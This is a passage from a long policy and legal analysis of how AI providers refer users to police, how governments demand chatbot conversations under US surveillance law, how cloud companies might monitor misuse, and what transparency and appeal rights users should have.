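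Much of this argument is about the threshold for reporting. A duty to report credible and imminent threats would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, since OpenAI's staff had looked for such a threat and decided there was none. Van Dort concedes that her proposal might not settle cases like it. A broader duty to report anything worrying would have covered the account, but also an unknown number of novelists, gamers and angry teenagers. American child protection law applies only to what providers actually know, and does not require them to search. If a duty to report threats worked the same way, a company could reduce its legal risk by searching less.

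A narrow duty to report explicit and imminent threats seems reasonable, but it would probably change little at a company that already reports them. A broad duty is hard to justify until we know what share of current referrals are false alarms. Diab proposes instead that governments negotiate voluntary standards with the companies, with help from police and mental health professionals. That could begin sooner, but a company could drop the standards at any time. The law could at least require every provider to record each serious case it considers and why it did or did not refer it, and to show those records to an outside inspector.

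### What a referral should include

Intelligence agencies also pass private messages to the police when they contain evidence of a crime. Under FISA, anything they share for that purpose must carry a statement that nobody may use it in a criminal case without the Attorney General's advance permission. Other surveillance rules described earlier cover missing context and mistakes. OpenAI has publicly adopted only some of the equivalents:

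| Practice | In surveillance law | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defined purpose | Evidence of a crime | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Named approver | The Attorney General, for use in a criminal case | Trained staff with expert advice, but no named official |
| Context | Applicants for surveillance orders must disclose facts that cast doubt on their claims | Reviewers read the surrounding conversation, but it is unclear how much the police receive |
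| Record of use | Permission for each criminal case | A total for one quarter, without results |
| Correction | The NSA must revise or recall reports based on improper targeting | Appeals against bans, but no published way to withdraw a referral |

OpenAI has gone furthest in limiting the purposes for which it reports users to the police. Its test is public and fairly narrow. But the company cannot control how the police use a conversation once they have it. If officers receive a man's chats because he threatened his neighbour and find that he also buys drugs, a note from OpenAI limiting use of the chats would not stop them from charging him over the drugs. FISA's restriction on use works because the Attorney General has authority over federal prosecutors. For AI referrals, a legislature would have to impose the limit.

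A named senior employee should approve every referral to the police and every decision not to refer a serious case. About a dozen people discussed the Tumbler Ridge account, and the public still does not know who made the final decision. Gizmodo described an earlier rule that let a human reviewer report an imminent threat to others to the police. When minutes matter, it may be right for a single reviewer to act alone, but someone more senior should review the case the same day.

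When a provider reports a user, it should send the police both sides of every conversation its reviewers relied on, along with any evidence against their suspicion, such as the user's remark that he is writing a thriller. The FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page were flawed largely because agents left out evidence that weakened their case. Sending more context exposes more of the user's private life, but the provider can limit this by leaving out unrelated conversations, which the police could still seek with a warrant.

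Providers also need to learn what happened after each report. Police will not discuss open investigations in detail, but they could say whether they already knew about the danger, found one they had not known about, found none, or could not tell. With a few hundred answers, OpenAI could begin to estimate how often it is wrong. It could also see how often investigators learned something new from its reports, which is what PCLOB asked about the telephone records programme.

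A correction has to reach everyone who received the original report. In the Brazilian case, any correction would have had to pass from OpenAI to the FBI, then to the ministry in Brasília, and then to the local police while the man was still in custody. In March, OpenAI promised to review past cases to find people it should have reported. The same staff could also look for reports it should not have made and tell the police about those mistakes.

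Canada's new Commission could ask for all of this, because its guidelines must cover what information companies send to the RCMP and how they send it. The bill requires the Commission to consider privacy and freedom of expression when it writes the guidelines. But they would apply only to what companies send, so a rule on what the police must send back, or delete when a report turns out to be wrong, would need separate legislation or an agreement with the RCMP.

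## Government demands on AI providers

A provider that never volunteers anything to the police may still have to hand over conversations, because governments can demand them. American officials have several ways of doing so:

| Route | What it can obtain | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Name, email address, payment details | Usually a prosecutor or agency, without a judge |
| Search warrant | Prompts, replies and files | A judge, on probable cause |
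| Emergency request | What is needed to prevent death or serious injury | The provider |
| Section 702 directive | Communications of a foreigner abroad | The executive branch, under rules the FISA Court reviews yearly |

The FBI can also learn limited facts about a user's identity through a national security letter, which needs no judge.

### Which conversations need a warrant

The choice of route depends largely on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that carry messages or that store and process data for the public. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that AI providers fit this description, and that both a user's prompts and the model's replies are "contents", which the government needs a warrant to obtain. She notes that for over 20 years courts have treated what people send to a website as a communication,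 even though only a computer receives it.

On some readings of the Stored Communications Act, however, officials need no warrant for content that is more than 180 days old or that the user has already opened (Pell and Salgado 2026, *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*). Chatbot users normally read each reply at once, so the second exception could cover most stored replies. Pell and Salgado want Congress to replace both exceptions with a single warrant rule.

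The Fourth Amendment may protect chatbot histories where statutes do not. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with a provider, and that the government needs a warrant to read them. But the Supreme Court has held that people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give a third party, such as a bank. As of May 2026, no federal court seemed to have decided which rule applies to chatbot histories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

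Government lawyers could argue that a chatbot user resembles the bank's customer, because the user is writing to the company itself. That argument became harder to make in June, when the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had obtained about two hours of a robbery suspect's location data from Google, and the court held 6 to 3 that obtaining it was a search. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the majority did not accept that people give up constitutional protection by agreeing to an app's terms. Best Lawyers cautions that *Chatrie* is about location and that *Warshak* is the better authority for chat logs.

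Courts do not seem to have decided whether a provider's own safety records, such as a classifier's score marking a conversation as likely planning for violence, are account records or part of the conversation. The Act's definition of contents includes information about a communication's meaning, which suggests that the police should need a warrant for the score too. A provider that keeps scores for years after deleting the conversations should settle its position before an investigator asks for them.

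### Known warrants for chatbot prompts

The first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT data came from an investigation into child abuse websites. An undercover agent had been chatting with a site's administrator, whose real name investigators did not know. The administrator mentioned some of his ChatGPT conversations, including one in which he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. According to the Congressional Research Service, prosecutors then obtained a warrant in September 2025 that identified him by his prompts and ChatGPT's replies. It required OpenAI to disclose his name, internet addresses and other identifying details.

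In another case, the FBI already knew whom it was investigating. Court Watch reports that agents obtained a warrant in January 2026 for the Grok conversations of a man accused of harassing a couple. The agents received prompts that had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife.

Police can also find conversations on a suspect's phone without asking the provider, so figures on demands to providers understate how often investigators read people's chats. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that *The Washington Post* identified at least 12 American court cases in two years that involved chatbot histories.

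The Sherlock Holmes warrant was unusual because it used the text of a conversation to identify a person. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, thinks it was narrow enough, since one specific prompt and two long replies were very unlikely to match anyone else. But she warns of "reverse prompt warrants" that could expose everybody who asked about a subject. If police investigating a poisoning requested data on every user who had asked how thallium works, they would get data on chemistry students and crime writers, and perhaps on the poisoner too.

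Requests for data on many users at once can grow quickly once a company shows that it can answer them. Warrants for data on everyone near a crime scene came to make up more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States. Google eventually moved users' location histories onto their own devices, so it no longer had the data to hand over. An AI provider would find this harder to do because it uses stored conversations to look for misuse. It could still insist on telling the judge how many accounts match before it reveals any of them. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the account or accounts unambiguously, which gives the company grounds to refuse broad searches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants AI companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court.

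### How many demands providers receive

Requests to OpenAI have risen about elevenfold since late 2024:

| Period | Account data | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 government requests for content, but only one of ten emergency requests. The company's policy is to ask officers who claim an emergency to explain why they cannot get ordinary legal process in time. This caution is sensible because criminals have obtained data from other technology companies by sending forged emergency requests.

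Anthropic received two requests for content and 20 for account data in the second half of 2025, after none in the first half. It provided data in nine cases. It also received seven requests to preserve data while investigators sought the legal authority to obtain it.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the rate at which it received government requests for content in the first half of the year. The periods differ, but most police access to ChatGPT conversations through OpenAI may now begin with the company's own monitoring. A warrant rule does not limit access that begins this way.

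These reports contain almost no information about national security demands. OpenAI is allowed to disclose only that it received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic only that it received between 0 and 99 in 2024, so either company may have received none.

### Which companies Section 702 can reach

Under Section 702, the government sends orders called directives to "electronic communication service providers". FISA takes part of its definition of that term from the Stored Communications Act, and Pervaiz (2026) examines how that Act's categories relate to AI services. If Pfefferkorn is right that the Act covers AI providers, the government could probably have sent them directives even under FISA's old definition.

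In 2023, the surveillance judges ruled that a company did not have to comply with a directive because the law did not cover its type of business, reportedly a data centre for cloud computing. Congress then widened the law's definition in April 2024 to cover almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The new definition has exceptions for hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities such as libraries, but Goitein argues that it still covers barber shops, gyms and office landlords. The Biden administration promised to use the change only for the type of company in the 2023 case, but that promise does not bind later administrations.

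The wider definition matters to AI providers mainly because many run models in other companies' data centres. The government could in principle order a data centre's operator to help without approaching the AI company. The operator might hold only encrypted data or be unable to separate one user's prompts from everyone else's. Goitein fears that businesses in this position would have to let the NSA use their equipment and trust it to take only its targets' messages. She is describing what the law permits, and there is no public evidence that the NSA has obtained AI conversations this way.

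A directive to an AI provider could seek the chats of anyone who qualifies as a Section 702 target. These chats would usually contain fewer messages written by Americans than an email account would, because the target is writing to a machine. They could still reveal a great deal about Americans, for example if a target pasted in an American colleague's letters and asked for a summary. Zero data retention would not necessarily prevent collection, because directives can require providers to help acquire future messages.

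Companies must still comply with existing directives even though Section 702 has lapsed, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In November, the heads of the Justice Department, the CIA and the ODNI asked Congress to restore the law.

### What Yahoo could and could not contest

In 2007, Yahoo tested whether a provider could refuse surveillance directives issued under the temporary law that preceded Section 702. It argued that the surveillance violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. Judge Walton of the FISA Court ordered it to comply in April 2008. The government then sought fines of at least $250,000 a day, and Yahoo began handing over data while it appealed. It lost the appeal in August at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review.

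The appeal judges let Yahoo assert its customers' rights, which mattered because the customers did not know about the surveillance and could not object themselves. But the judges held that the government did not need a warrant to gather foreign intelligence from people it reasonably believed to be abroad. They also relied on the government's assurance that it kept no database of incidentally collected information about Americans it had not targeted. Thirteen years later, the FBI was running almost three million searches a year for Americans in Section 702 data.

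Yahoo's lawyers had to argue without seeing some of the material the government gave the judges. The court published a censored opinion in 2009, but the public did not learn officially that Yahoo was the challenger until 2013.

An AI provider could similarly argue that the law does not cover it, or that a directive is unlawful. It would have little basis for disputing the choice of a particular target, because it would not normally see the government's reasons. Even if the provider won, Congress could change the law, as it did when it changed the definition after the company won the 2023 case.

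### When a private search becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment applies to a provider's searches only if the provider acts as the government's agent, but a company can become an agent without a direct order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed but did not require railways to test workers for drugs. The government had removed legal obstacles to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests, and claimed a right to the results. The court held that this was enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply, though it also found the tests reasonable.

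American law on child sexual abuse material largely avoids this problem because it requires providers to report the material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) but does not require them to look for it. Appeals courts have therefore usually treated providers' scans as private searches, so prosecutors can use the results.

*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) concerned what happened after AOL's software recognised one of four images attached to an email as known abuse material. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC without opening it, and an NCMEC analyst opened the message and all four attachments. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was a government body or at least an agent of the government, because Congress had given it special duties and powers. The court also held that NCMEC had conducted a new search, because its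 analyst had looked at more than AOL had. Ackerman's conviction still stood, because a later panel held that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

Appeals courts disagree about whether police may open a file without a warrant when only a provider's software has examined it. In 2021, one court held that police needed a warrant to view images that Google had matched automatically but no employee had opened. This question matters more for classifiers, which judge new material instead of matching known files. Such a classifier produced 2,018 of Anthropic's 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. If an employee reads a flagged conversation before the provider reports it, police can read the same part without a warrant at less legal risk. The user loses some privacy either way, but a human check may stop a false report.

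If Congress required every AI provider to scan conversations for planned violence and report what it found, a defendant could argue that the law had turned the scan into a government search. The government would have had no warrant and no reason to suspect him when the scan began, so a judge might exclude the conversation and any evidence the police found because of it. The mandate could thus endanger prosecutions that would have succeeded if the provider had scanned voluntarily. The same question would arise if the United States copied Canada's Bill C-34, which in practice makes chatbots look for threats.

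Prosecutors could respond that users had accepted monitoring in the terms of service, that preventing attacks is a special need like railway safety, or that the police had relied on the law in good faith. But the good-faith argument tends to weaken once a court has ruled a practice unlawful, and a programme that scans everyone would be hard to defend as reasonable. A government that cared only about stopping attacks might accept the risk of losing some trials.

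A recent agreement between Anthropic and the US government may raise this issue without any new law. In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect security risks proactively and report malicious activity to the government. The department could reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments. A user whom Anthropic later reported might argue that the company had searched his account under government pressure. Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic was scanning for its own reasons long before the agreement, and courts consider a company's own motives. The full terms would matter, especially whether they require Anthropic to examine users' conversations.

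### Monitoring through cloud companies

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented computers, no AI provider is watching for misuse. The cloud company may be the only business able to notice it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, add that a weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by using more computing power on a problem. Checks on a model before release may therefore miss what a customer can later do with it. They discuss three kinds of cloud monitoring and doubt whether any is ready.

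**Identity checks** would require cloud companies to know who their customers are, as banks do. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but does not appear to have adopted it. The rule would have required cloud companies to check the identities of foreign customers and report when those customers trained very powerful models. Goemans and colleagues note that critics consider identity checks incompatible with privacy rules. The checks might deter a careless criminal and help investigators trace an attack, but they don't show what a customer is doing, and a determined group could evade them through a front company.

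**Inspection after a trigger** would let the cloud company learn something about how customers use its services without letting its staff browse their activity. Software would examine a limited set of customers' activity, and the company would keep and read particular logs only after a very precise signal of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. If only one customer in a million were doing such work, false flags would outnumber real ones once the software wrongly flagged more than about one innocent customer in a million.

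This method also works mainly when the cloud company itself serves the model. A customer who rents bare machines can use confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted during processing so the cloud company cannot read it. Monitoring such a customer's content would need technical advances, and Goemans and colleagues question whether it would be legal or commercially workable at the necessary scale. Customers' contracts may forbid it, and a government mandate could make the company a state agent.

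A cloud company can monitor patterns of computing use without reading any content. It might notice an unusual surge from a customer running a model for days to find flaws in software. But a security firm looking for flaws to repair produces the same surge, and as heavy use becomes normal, an attacker may no longer stand out.

Goemans and colleagues think the methods are most promising when combined. A content warning and a surge in computing could together justify reading selected logs, unless the activity fits a verified customer's legitimate business. Two signals are much better than one only if innocent customers rarely set off both. The security firm would set off both, so clearing it would depend mostly on the identity check.

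Cloud monitoring would create a new store of sensitive information that the government could demand. Officials could subpoena identity records, and the 2024 definition of "electronic communication service provider" probably lets them send Section 702 directives to the companies that hold the logs. A cloud company that builds a tool for reading customers' prompts should expect requests to use it in unrelated investigations.

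### When the government is the user

All these rules apply when the government wants information about somebody else's use of AI. When an agency itself uses a model to analyse communications, the provider may be unable to see the prompts, especially on a classified network, and has to rely on its contract to limit what the agency does.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a provider can limit how the government uses its models. The company was one of four to receive Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to Legis1. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains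 that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The government's concern is reasonable, because a military commander cannot depend on a tool that its supplier might restrict during an operation. But a provider cannot enforce a ban on surveillance if it can neither see how an agency uses its model nor change what the model does. It can only refuse to sell, and the agency can then buy from a competitor.

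The effect of even an enforceable ban depends on how an agency interprets its wording. Restore the Fourth, a group that opposes mass surveillance, argues that the NSA would not regard its Section 702 work as "domestic mass surveillance" because it targets foreigners abroad, no matter how many Americans' messages it also collects. An agency could therefore run a model over the entire database and believe it was complying with the contract. A ban would be clearer if it named specific activities, such as using a model to search for Americans in Section 702 data without the approvals required for an ordinary query.

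A promise to use a model only for lawful purposes has a similar weakness when the law is permissive or secret. *Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance and Calls for Reforms to FISA* (Wyden, 2026) points out that agencies can buy Americans' location data from brokers but would need a warrant to compel a company to hand it over. Senator Wyden asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyse information collected in bulk about Americans, and none denied that they could. A provider also cannot judge what it has agreed to if it does not know the secret interpretation of Section 702 that Wyden has complained about.

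Inspectors general, the FISA Court and congressional committees are better placed than a provider to monitor an agency because they can see classified work and have public authority, but they need records. An agency could log each prompt that draws on Americans' data, the data the model opened and how officials used the answer, and let its inspector general test whether the log is complete. Providers could make such a log a condition of sale without asking to read it. Congress would still have to decide which uses to forbid, because an agency could avoid one provider's conditions by switching to another.

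## Public disclosure, notice and remedies

Judges, auditors and inspectors see secret material on the public's behalf. The public can assess their work only if some of it is eventually disclosed, and people whose messages an agency mishandled can complain only if they find out.

### What the government must publish

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the Director of National Intelligence to review every FISA Court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law, and to publish as much of it as possible. The director can redact passages. If even a redacted version would endanger national security, the director can withhold the opinion but must publish a summary of the legal interpretation. The government now has 180 days to do this (Baratta 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). It must also publish yearly statistics on court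 orders, targets and searches for US persons.

Disclosure has had some effect. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018, it accepted the FBI's refusal to report how many searches it ran for Americans. A court opinion released the next year showed that the FBI was able to count them, as Senator Wyden noted in *Wyden Statement on New Revelations About Spying on Americans*. ODNI began publishing yearly estimates of these searches in 2022. The court had also pressed the FBI for better records, so publication was not the only cause.

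In May 2023, ODNI released the opinion that described searches for protesters, January 6 suspects and political donors. Demand Progress' *Newly Declassified Opinion Reveals Continued Abuse of FISA Section 702* said the news put the law's renewal at risk. Congress renewed the law eleven months later, but also wrote most of the FBI's new search rules into it. The publicity came too late to explain the large fall in FBI searches in 2022, but it probably made the new rules harder to abandon.

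### The opinion of March 17, 2026

ODNI can meet the 180-day deadline for publishing the court's yearly Section 702 opinion. The court issued its opinion on March 18, 2025, and ODNI published a redacted version on September 12, two days before the deadline. The following year's opinion, in which the judge objected to the agencies' filtering tools, is still secret.

Wyden tried to get the classified surveillance opinion released early. On April 30, 2026, with Section 702 due to expire that night, he agreed to support a 45-day extension in return for help from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). Cotton and Warner wrote to the Director of National Intelligence and the acting Attorney General that they "expect" the opinion's release within 15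 days. Wyden's office announced the deal as *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026). But Cotton and Warner could only ask for the release, and the officials who could release the opinion had not promised to do so. They did not release it by May 15.

In June Senator Ron Wyden proposed a further five-week extension with transparency conditions and no change to surveillance powers, but Republicans blocked it, according to his office's release *Republicans Block Wyden Bill to Extend FISA for Five Weeks* (2026). The legal deadline for the opinion passed on September 13. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded the opinion again in October, according to a list of *Press Releases* from Wyden's office. On November 24, when the opinion was 72 days overdue, EPIC sued ODNI in Washington under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) because ODNI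 had not answered EPIC's October request.

As of December 5, ODNI does not appear to have released the opinion or publicly explained why it is withholding it. The opinion may well describe methods that need protection, but the law already allows redactions and, as a last resort, a summary. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The accusation may be right about the motive, but nobody outside the government can check until the opinion is public.

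The missed deadline may be little help to EPIC. FOIA lets agencies withhold properly classified information. A federal court in California also ruled that EFF could not rely on the 2015 publication rule in a FOIA case, as EFF reported in *Court Denies EFF Effort to Obtain Classified Significant Surveillance Court Opinions*, though the judge in Washington does not have to follow that ruling. In 2021 the Supreme Court declined to consider whether the public has a right to see the surveillance court's opinions, a decision Wyden criticised in *Wyden Renews Call to End Secret Law Following Supreme Court’s Refusal*.

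Even a successful lawsuit can produce documents too late to matter. The Cato Institute sued the FBI for records of Section 702 violations and won a court order in March. The FBI finished its review five days later, then withheld the records for more than two weeks as the law's April expiry date approached (Cato Institute, 2026).

The officials who must publish an opinion work for the administration it may embarrass, and nothing happens to them if they are late. A better rule would make publication the default. The court could prepare a redacted version itself and release it on day 180 unless the government persuaded a judge to allow more time.

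### Expiry dates as leverage

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. Members who want changes can refuse to vote for renewal until they get them, and the agencies have to defend their record in the meantime. Earlier renewals lasted more than five years, but according to Lawfare (2025), House Speaker Mike Johnson cut the 2024 renewal to two years to win votes.

That brought the next debate over renewal forward to April 2026. Republicans who wanted stronger privacy rules helped defeat a five-year and an 18-month extension. The House then passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026), but it stalled in the Senate.

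Renewal finally failed in June for reasons that had little to do with search rules. President Trump chose Bill Pulte, whom critics called unqualified, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats refused to support renewal until the Senate had confirmed a permanent director. On June 11 the House voted down a last short extension, with 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats opposed, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Section 702 lapsed the next day. Five days later Trump said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill.

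Collection continued under the FISA Court's March approval, but some members of Congress expected a company to challenge this. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) says the court settled the question in 2008, when Yahoo refused to comply after Section 702's predecessor expired. The Congressional Research Service describes the same ruling and adds that companies keep their protection from customers' lawsuits while they comply. Companies that refuse risk heavy fines, which gives them a strong reason to cooperate.

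Both sides have cited the lapse as evidence. Before June, Johnson warned that about 65 percent of the President's daily security briefing depended on the surveillance. When the briefings continued, much of the urgency disappeared. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could easily remove.

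The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants to make Section 702 permanent and leave any changes to ordinary legislation. It also argues that a warrant requirement would make collecting intelligence much harder or even impossible. Its case for permanence has some merit, since a programme that protects the country should not depend on a dispute over an election bill. But the 2024 reforms passed as part of a renewal. Congressional leaders have repeatedly offered renewals that members could not amend, and without a deadline they would have even less reason to allow a vote on warrants.

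Surveillance can continue under the court's yearly approval after the law expires, which makes a lapse safe enough for reformers to threaten but also lets the government wait them out. In 2024 the administration obtained a new approval shortly before the law was due to expire, and the ACLU complained that this bypassed Congress. In 2026 the reformers let the law expire, but they have so far obtained neither a warrant rule nor the secret opinion. The current approval lasts until March 17, 2027, so the agencies face little pressure before then.

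Expiry is also a crude tool, because the lapse repealed a whole title of FISA, including sections that required agencies to get a court order before targeting an American abroad. Existing orders and their rules continue for now. In early June, Senators Cotton and Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sought a way around the deadline by asking the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap in surveillance. If a President could fill the gap that way, Congress would have much less to bargain with.

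As of December 5, Congress does not appear to have restored the law. Sledge reports that Warner and Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the yearly defence bill, which Congress rarely fails to pass. Opponents would rather wait for the incoming Democratic majority, which they expect to demand reforms.

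A legislature that orders AI providers to look for certain kinds of misuse could give each power its own expiry date and make the limits on storage, searches and sharing permanent. Lawmakers could then let one badly run programme end without threatening the rest.

### Standing and notice in American courts

To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the court can remedy. This test is hard to meet for anyone who objects to secret surveillance.

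In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. They regularly spoke with people abroad whom the government was likely to target, and some had started flying overseas to talk in person. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. The majority reasoned that the government might never target their contacts, might use some other power if it did, or might not get the surveillance court's approval. Even with approval, it might fail to collect anything or might not pick up the plaintiffs' own messages. The majority held that the injury had to be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs could not create one by spending money to avoid surveillance they merely feared.

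The government had assured the Supreme Court that someone would still be able to challenge Section 702, because prosecutors had to notify defendants when they used evidence from surveillance under it. It later emerged that prosecutors had not been notifying defendants when the surveillance had only led them to the evidence they used. No defendant received notice until October 2013, more than five years after Congress passed the law. Hasbajrami's late notice was one result of this practice.

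Prosecutors now give notice in some cases, but the duty has large gaps. It applies only when the government plans to use evidence "obtained or derived from" the surveillance against someone in a legal proceeding. The government decides what counts as derived, and investigators can sometimes find the same facts another way and rely on that evidence instead. People who are never prosecuted get no notice. Defendants who get notice can ask a judge to review the surveillance, but the judge normally examines the secret papers without the defence, and defence lawyers have almost never seen them.

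Proof of surveillance may not be enough either. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, persuaded an appeals court in 2017 that the NSA's upstream collection had plausibly captured some of its enormous traffic. Courts later dismissed the case because they accepted that the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

### Britain's tribunal

British law assumes that people cannot prove they were watched, so complainants to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal need to show only that their situation might put them at risk of surveillance. Anyone can complain without a lawyer or a fee. The tribunal can then demand the agencies' records, and if it finds a breach, it can cancel warrants, order the deletion of data and award compensation.

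When the facts are secret, the tribunal can assume for the sake of argument that the surveillance took place. Lawyers for both sides then argue in public about whether it would have been lawful, and the judges examine in private what the agency actually did.

Amnesty International's American branch lost in *Clapper* because it could not show that anyone had intercepted its messages. Two years later, in a case brought by Amnesty's London organisation and others, the tribunal examined the files of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It initially named the wrong organisation, then told Amnesty that GCHQ had lawfully intercepted some of its messages but kept them longer than GCHQ's rules allowed. Amnesty received no compensation.

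The UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal reviews complaints independently, but most complainants don't learn whether they were watched. If the tribunal finds nothing unlawful, it says only that it has made no determination in the complainant's favour, which could mean that there was no surveillance or that it was lawful. The tribunal upholds few complaints, and as the MI5 case showed, it may not order the deletion of unlawfully held data if it thinks that would harm national security.

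In 2022 President Biden created a similar U.S. complaints process for people in approved foreign countries, mainly in Europe, with a special review court that can order agencies to correct violations. Complainants do not have to prove that anyone watched them. Biden set this up to keep personal data flowing from Europe, and Americans generally cannot use the process.

### Notice and appeals at AI providers

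Users can appeal when a provider closes their account, and Anthropic has reversed bans on appeal. But the company that closed the account also decides the appeal. It should at least tell the user which conversation led to the ban, unless this would expose an investigation or a detector. Without that information, a novelist banned over a murder scene may not realise that she needs to explain it.

*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their teenager's account over violence.

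American wiretap law offers a model for notifying users whose conversations an employee has read and cleared. After an ordinary criminal wiretap ends, the people named in the order generally receive notice within 90 days, though a judge can delay it for good cause. A provider could similarly notify users some months after the review. But an attacker could learn which phrases trigger review by opening hundreds of accounts, trying a different phrase on each and seeing which accounts received a notice. The provider could reduce this risk by sending notices at irregular intervals, leaving out the phrase that triggered the review, and excluding accounts that looked like tests.

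Users who suspect that an employee has improperly looked at their conversations need somewhere outside the company to complain. A body like Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal could check the access logs without asking the user for proof. It could also give clearer answers than the tribunal does, because confirming that no employee opened a conversation would rarely endanger anyone.

### What a provider's report should contain

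OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on hackers, fraudsters and propagandists they have stopped from using their models. These reports help other companies recognise the same tactics. But the companies choose the cases, so readers see successes and learn almost nothing about innocent users who came under suspicion. The government also chose which successes of the telephone records programme to present, and they no longer looked impressive once PCLOB compared them with the files.

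OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, on preventing violence, is due in early 2027. For it to be more useful than a set of success stories, it would need figures like these, all for the same period:

| Figure | What it would tell readers | Could it help adversaries? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations scanned | How much use escapes checking, such as under zero data retention | Slightly, if it identifies unmonitored products |
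| Conversations flagged, by kind of misuse | How many users come under suspicion | Little, if the categories are broad |
| Conversations staff read, and the number of users | How much privacy people lose | No |
| Referrals by country | Where a flag can lead to a police visit | No, but a very small count could identify someone |
| What police found | Whether referrals help | Only while a case is open |
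| Share of flags that were false | How far to trust the detectors | Little |
| Share of misuse missed | What the detectors cannot see | Yes |
| Bans, appeals and reversals | How often the provider admits a mistake | No |

Information about which cases a provider's detectors miss is the most sensitive to disclose. If a provider disclosed that its detectors caught most requests for malware in English but few in another language, attackers would switch languages. The provider should give those details to an outside inspector and publish a single rough figure, or delay publishing them until it has fixed the weakness. Providers should keep exact thresholds and lists of suspicious phrases secret for the same reason.

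Most of the other totals are safe to publish. The American government discloses the number of its Section 702 targets each year, and a spy can't tell from the total whether he is one of them. A user planning fraud would learn just as little from the number of conversations OpenAI's staff had read. If some countries had only one or two referrals, the provider could publish a combined total for their region.

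The figures also need clear definitions. One user can have many flagged conversations, and one conversation can set off several detectors, so a provider should count users as well as flags. It should also state which products and tools the totals leave out. The FBI failed to do this with its filtering tool. An outside auditor should check the totals against the provider's logs before publication, and the provider should correct old reports when it finds a gap.

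## Cryptographic proof that monitoring rules were followed

An auditor usually has to trust records that the audited organisation keeps, and often has to read private material to check them. Cryptography can ease both problems by letting the organisation make any later change to its records detectable, and prove facts about them without revealing their contents.

### Four cryptographic tools

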